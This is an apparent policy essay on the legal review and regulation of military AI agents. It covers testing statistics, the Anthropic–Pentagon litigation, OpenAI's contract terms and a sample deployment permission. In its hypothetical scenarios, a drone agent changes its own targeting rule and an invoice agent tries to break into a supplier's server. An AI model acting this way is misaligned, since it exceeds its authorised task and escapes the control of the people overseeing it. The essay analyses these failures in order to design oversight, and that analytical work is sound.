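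A simulator can run thousands of trials quickly, but live trials are slow. If each trial took a full night at the bridge, one unit would need more than eight years to run 3,000 of them. The Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days of release. Running 3,000 trials per configuration in that time would mean 100 trials a day for one configuration and 2,000 a day for 20 configurations.

Published drone trials are much smaller. The boundary software that Ramos Silva and Burke tested worked in all 62 trials that challenged it. By the same rule, this shows only that it fails less than about 5 per cent of the time. Engineers can reasonably trust it more than that because they can read the code that compares a position with a boundary, which they can't do for the model that decides whether a lorry is hostile.

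### Why an opponent upsets the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers can easily break the first assumption by accident. If they replay 30 recorded nights 100 times each, they have 3,000 trials, but if the outcome depends mostly on the recording, they learn little more than they would from 30. Thirty trials without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about one in ten. Counting every vehicle as a trial has a similar flaw, because the agent carries early results into later decisions, so a wrong guess at ten o'clock may affect how it treats every lorry until morning.

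In war, one trial affects the next because the enemy deliberately reuses tricks that work. A driver who gets a lorry across with a certain disguise will tell the next driver. Human sentries make different mistakes, but every copy of agent B runs the same model, so a trick that works at one bridge may work at all of them on the same night. The failure rate therefore rises as the enemy learns, and testers can't estimate it in advance as a fixed number.

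The second assumption fails because testers choose the conditions they can think of, while an enemy looks for those in which the system does worst. If one in 10,000 possible disguises fools the model, 3,000 random trials have about a 75% chance of missing it, but an enemy who finds it can use it every time. Civilians may suffer most, since an enemy could also learn how to make a bus look like a target.

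The directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A team that plays the enemy can find serious faults, but its results don't give a failure rate, because the number of failures depends on how clever the team was. An army also needs tests that measure the failure rate, and it should report the two kinds of results separately. The directive also requires monitoring after fielding, which is the only way to discover tricks that nobody thought of beforehand.

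The Geneva text was revised to assume slightly less about what testing can achieve. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that the people in charge understood a system's capabilities, limits and anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said on 3 September that he had changed a paragraph because understanding is difficult to ensure, and that states would instead ensure that a system "can be understood". He described the adopted requirement the same way at the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Even this weaker requirement is hard to meet for something as opaque as a language model.

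### An agent that changes its plan

A review loses its value if the system can change what the lawyers approved. The December draft guards against this by barring systems from significantly changing their own "mission parameters", but agent B may keep changing its plan throughout the night. At eleven it replaces a drone with a weak battery. At one it notices lorries using a ford 800 metres downstream and sends a drone there. At three, after an unlit lorry gets across the bridge, it starts to treat unlit lorries as hostile.

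If mission parameters include everything that determines what the system does next, agent B could break the rule several times a night in normal operation. An army would have to either ignore the rule or give up replanning, which is the main reason for using an agent.

On a narrower reading, the parameters are the limits people set beforehand: the area, the hours, the types of target and the number of attacks. An agent that replans within those limits has not modified a parameter. The agent may then replace the drone, but flying to the ford is a breach if the ford lies outside the commander's area. This reading fits the draft better because, under the same list of measures, states are to limit those four things. It is also close to the reading Türkiye recorded when it joined the consensus.

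The narrower reading does not cover the change at three o'clock, because the bridge order does not specify which types of target are permitted. That reading protects civilians only if the army must set all four limits before the system can start.

The draft also requires that the system *cannot* make such changes. An instruction to stay near the bridge would not be enough, since the model might not follow it, but a boundary in separate software that the model cannot edit would satisfy the rule. The draft's wording on real-time machine learning needs a similarly practical reading, because an agent that saves the note "unlit lorries are hostile" and reads it again the next evening has changed its own targeting without any training.

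### What armies can ask of suppliers

Much of the information a reviewer needs belongs to the company that built the system. Goussac and Liivoja write that a state may be unable to get or use this information because of trade secrets, possible liability, classification and a shortage of technical expertise among reviewers. The best time to address these obstacles is while negotiating the purchase contract, when the army can still buy from another company.

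Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. Contracts could also require the documents needed for a legal review, and repeated assessments as a system changes. For agent B, the army might demand notice before any model update and the results of every test, including failed ones. A policy brief by Arguello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, covers similar topics, as well as secure decommissioning and the risk of dependence on a foreign supplier.

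States also need to be able to check what suppliers tell them. In November 2025 the British defence ministry launched a pilot, the AI Model Arena, which tests models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This should help a buyer choose between models. But the pilot evaluates models, so the army would still have to test the one it chose with its own drones, cameras and munitions.

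Short delivery schedules make this harder. Britain now aims to deliver digital programmes within three years and equipment within five. The Pentagon's 2023 Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Goussac and Boulanin found that public documents did not make clear how the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI would work on such a timetable.

The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) has tried to make reviews more concrete. It announced a "field manual" in *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026) and released it in June as *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). The compendium describes fictional wars on land, at sea and in the air, with a mission, possible targets and legal questions for each scenario. Users add their own weapons and rules.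 They can start from an existing system and ask how it could be used lawfully, or start from the mission and work out what a lawful system would need, such as a precise geographical boundary or a way for people to override it.

The second method suits agent B because it requires the army to decide on the mission before choosing the tools. The scenarios also vary factors such as civilian presence, the reliability of intelligence, the environment and the quality of communications, each in a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. Those four variables alone give 81 combinations, so a handful of demonstrations can cover only a small share of them. The compendium gives no legal answers. It also has no scenarios for cyberspace, so the lawyers reviewing agent A would have to write their own.

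One of its questions is whether the autonomous system would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect, which suggests a better standard than an arbitrary failure rate. To answer the question, the army would have to test soldiers at the same bridge and count their mistakes too.

### A system that nobody submits for review

A technician with the right passwords might connect a commercial agent to armed quadcopters in minutes. Article 36 would probably still apply once the military unit adopted the result as a weapon, but no lawyer would know about it. This is the most serious objection to attaching rules to the assembled system, because fewer systems will pass through a procurement office as they become easier to assemble.

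Goussac and Boulanin describe Ukraine's Brave1 marketplace, where front-line units, rather than headquarters, choose from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and AI intelligence systems. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, though few details are public. Even a good review of each product would not cover a system that a unit builds by combining two of them. Ukraine's digital ministry has said that it does not intend to propose regulation of AI in defence, since it does not want to slow innovation during the war.

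An army can deal with part of the problem by having lawyers approve a range of configurations in advance, such as any of three tested models with a certain grenade, boundary and set of permitted targets. The munition-release mechanism could then stay locked unless it detects an approved configuration. A technician could still replace the mechanism with a cheap motor and a clamp, but would have to do so knowingly, and commanders could forbid it.

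Advance approval does not cover armed groups that hold no reviews, or agent D, which includes no weapon. It would also not cover the supply agent that takes over a camp's drones. The useful review in that case is of the drones. When an army buys ordinary remotely piloted drones, its lawyers and engineers could ask whether software on the same network could fly them and release their munitions, and refuse approval until a separate key prevents this.

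## Rules attached to the deployment

Legal reviewers can approve agent B for certain kinds of use, but they cannot establish whether families will be sleeping beside the bridge on the night of an operation. Only the people planning that operation can check. This is the main reason to regulate deployments, because the law of war is applied to particular attacks rather than to models or equipment.

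The law also places its duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A deployment rule can name these people before the drones take off, which makes it harder for the commander, the technician and the supplier to blame one another afterwards.

Armed forces already restrict some weapons by how they use them. Just Security gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but operators largely piloted them until the final dive.

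Deployment rules also make much of the argument about definitions unnecessary. An army can list the networks agent A may enter, or specify the evidence an officer must see before approving agent C's proposals, without first deciding whether either agent is a weapon.

### The same drones at sea and in a town

Every attack must comply with three principles. Distinction limits attackers to targeting fighters and military objects, and proportionality prohibits excessive harm to civilians. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, including giving warning where circumstances permit and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

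Suppose a navy borrows agent B to protect an anchored supply ship from the enemy's remote-controlled explosive boats. The ship lies 15 kilometres offshore, and the navy has closed the surrounding water to civilian traffic. Distinction is fairly easy because the boats are low and fast and have no room for a crew. The model could still mistake a jet ski for one of them, so the navy might forbid attacks on anything with a person on board. Proportionality hardly matters if the drones hit an empty boat with nobody nearby. The navy can take most of its precautions before launch, by broadcasting the closure and checking at dusk for fishing boats.

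The bridge is a harder case if it is in a town. During a blackout everyone drives without lights, so an agent that treats unlit lorries as hostile would attack a baker's lorry as readily as one carrying ammunition. Even if it correctly identifies an ammunition lorry, the cargo might explode beside a block of flats. Whether the attack is proportionate then depends on how many people are inside and how badly the enemy needs that load. The size of the grenade is little help in judging either. A street that is empty at three in the morning may have a queue for bread at half past five. Precautions might mean waiting until the lorry is in the middle of the bridge, hovering low as a warning, or letting the lorry go.

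The model, drones and grenades are the same in both places, so a rule on the equipment alone would have to allow both uses or neither. If the rule also set conditions about place and time, it would be partly a deployment rule.

### A sample permission for agent B

An army could require a commander to sign a written permission before each deployment. For the bridge in the town, it might read:

| Item | Permission for the night of 14 May |
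|---|---|
| Issued by | Battalion commander, after advice from the brigade's lawyer |
| System | The reviewed configuration, with six quadcopters and one small grenade each. Any change of model, standing instructions or munition cancels this permission |
| Task | Stop enemy military vehicles from crossing the north bridge |
| Tools | Launch, move, read camera, request release. No command line, no internet access, no starting other agents |
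| Targets | Tanks, armoured carriers and military lorries. No people on foot, buses or ambulances. Driving without lights does not make a vehicle a target |
| Area | Fly within one kilometre of the bridge. Release munitions only over the bridge itself |
| Time | 21:00 to 05:00 |
| Number of attacks | Three releases, after which the system locks until the commander signs a new permission |
| Approval | The duty officer watches the live picture and turns a key for each release. No answer means no release |
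| Lost link | All releases lock and the drones return to the launch point |
| Stop | The duty officer and the commander each have a switch that locks releases and recalls the drones. Both test it at 20:45 |
| Log | Images, requests, approvals, refusals and changes, on a recorder the agent cannot alter. The lawyer reads it by noon |

Software outside the model can enforce the limits on area, hours and number of releases. It cannot reliably enforce the rule on targets, which depends on how the model interprets the images and on an officer who may be tired by four o'clock. The permission ends at five rather than six because of the bread queue, which equipment tests would not have revealed.

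If the officer's key means that the officer really selects each vehicle, the Pentagon's directive would treat this as semi-autonomous use. At sea, the navy might remove that requirement and let the agent attack uncrewed boats without approval for each one, which would make it an autonomous weapon again. It might still avoid senior review, because the directive exempts some supervised weapons that target equipment to defend crewed ships.

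### Anthropic's attempt to limit use by contract

Suppliers can also try to limit deployments through their contracts. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, its model for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a usage policy looser than Anthropic's commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. So the policy would apparently have allowed agent A, and probably agent C with a human crew, but not agent B acting without approvals.

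The two limits caused little trouble at first. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two limits.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for this work, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei wrote that the company had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. On surveillance, the company argued that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

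The government held that no supplier should have a say over lawful military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

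Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the formal designation on 3 March, under two procurement laws.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later said the second claim referred to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Such a requirement would be a serious defect in a missile defence contract, because a commander may have only seconds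 to act.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object. Anthropic wrote in a public statement that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas".

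### The litigation

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the first law, Section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. According to Defense News, she blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

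The technical evidence in her ruling shows that a contract can do little by itself. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change or shut down a deployed model, or enforce its usage policy through software. If a unit had used Claude to run agent B without telling Anthropic, the company would have had no direct way of finding out.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that such manipulation does not require a bad motive. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but the majority replied that the department would need new versions of Claude and that the company shapes each one through training. Defense News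 also quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress aimed the law at subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on use.

The majority conflates a limit on the deployment with a limit in the model. A contract clause restricts what the Pentagon may do with Claude, while training could make Claude refuse to do it. The worry has some basis, since a company that gives up a contract over a principle might also train that principle into its next model. But the department tests each new version before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would be insufficient.

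On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided on the petition by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law still stands.

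### What OpenAI's contract limits

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. The wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The next sentence cites Directive 3000.09, with its 2023 date, as the source of testing requirements. The directive is also the department's main policy on autonomous weapons, so it largely determines when this restriction applies.

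The directive requires human judgment rather than human control, so senior officials could approve agent B. If they did, the contract's wording would not stop an OpenAI model from directing agent B unless another law or policy required human control. OpenAI's public summary is much broader and rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

The contract also has the directive's other gaps. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it would provide no basis for restricting agent A under the contract. Agent C might fall under a separate clause on high-stakes decisions, but that clause applies only where the same authorities already require a person's approval.

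OpenAI says later changes in law or policy cannot loosen these terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. For testing, the contract cites the directive by date, which supports this claim. The words about human control carry no date, so the government could argue that they follow whatever policy is in force at the time. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) raised this issue in March, three months before the White House ordered a new version of the directive. If OpenAI is right, the contract also preserves the gaps in the 2023 version.

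OpenAI backs up the wording with other safeguards. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, including classifiers to detect prohibited uses, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. These safeguards give it a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, but agent B doesn't need one. Its model can run in a distant data centre and send commands to the drones as long as the radio link holds.

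### Who should set the limits

The White House's June memorandum ordering the directive's revision also set terms for suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Companies must also be unable to materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers for up to a year at a time. Breaking Defense read the termination clause as aimed at Anthropic, and noted that a waiver could allow the National Security Agency to keep using Claude Mythos.

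Taken literally, the rule against disabling systems applies more clearly to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's, because OpenAI operates safety software that might stop a request, while Anthropic had only a contractual promise and could not block anything. The government could still object to Anthropic's limits under another part of the memorandum, which calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

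The case for this policy is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If each supplier set its own limits, neighbouring units that had bought different models might have to fight under different rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that keeping control over lawful uses of a critical product creates operational uncertainty.

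Supporters of supplier limits reply that a developer knows how its model fails. Anthropic's point about reliability was similar to an aircraft maker refusing to certify a plane above a certain load, which it can do without claiming authority over the air force. Lawmakers have also left much of this area unsettled, so "lawful" often means whatever the executive considers lawful. The Foundation for American Innovation's open letter *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* objected to using a law meant to counter foreign infiltration against an American company that kept its safeguards.

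A supplier is well placed to warn that its model misidentifies lorries at night, and the army should have to respond with test results. A legislature is better placed to ban a type of warfare permanently, because it can bind every supplier and hear from people outside the industry. Until it acts, a company can still decline to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* finds that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system, but not whether the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what that system may lawfully do.

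Governments can also make commitments to one another about use. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the military point.

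Such a commitment would restrict how armies use AI without restricting which models or weapons they build. It would also be easy to satisfy, because the commander who types the bridge order is involved in a military decision, and so is an officer who approves agent C's targets without looking at them.

### Objections to relying on deployment rules

Armies keep their deployments secret, often for good reasons. A foreign inspector can count drones in a warehouse but cannot see the permissions a commander has signed, and even the company that made the model may not know how a unit uses it. Logs help only if someone outside the unit reads them, such as a military prosecutor, an inspector general or a legislative committee with access to secret material. That could work within a country that has such institutions, but it would do little to reassure an enemy.

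A commander can also change a permission in seconds. At half past one, with enemy vehicles approaching, he or she would be tempted to delete the line about the duty officer's key. The system could require a second person to confirm any change and record who made it, but soldiers will bypass this step if it takes too long. A better safeguard is to let commanders choose only among settings that the legal review has already covered. They could then shorten the hours or reduce the area immediately, but could not add a new class of target during the night.

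Military orders do not bind private users. The law of war applies to organised armed groups that are parties to a conflict, and criminal law applies to gangs, but neither kind of group will seek permission before using agent B. Controlling the supply of munitions and building safeguards into models are more useful against such users, though a group with an open-weight model can remove the safeguards.

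Agent D is the hardest case for deployment rules because the employee authorised it to compare invoices, not to hack. A rule that starts from the purpose of an attack cannot be applied when nobody planned one.

A civilian version of the permission could still have helped if it had blocked every action it did not list. The firm might have let the agent read the firm's files and email and open public websites, but required approval before it logged in to any outside server. The agent's attempt on the supplier's server would then have failed, even though nobody had foreseen it. But the software around the model would have to enforce that limit, and most small firms would depend on the agent's vendor to build it in.
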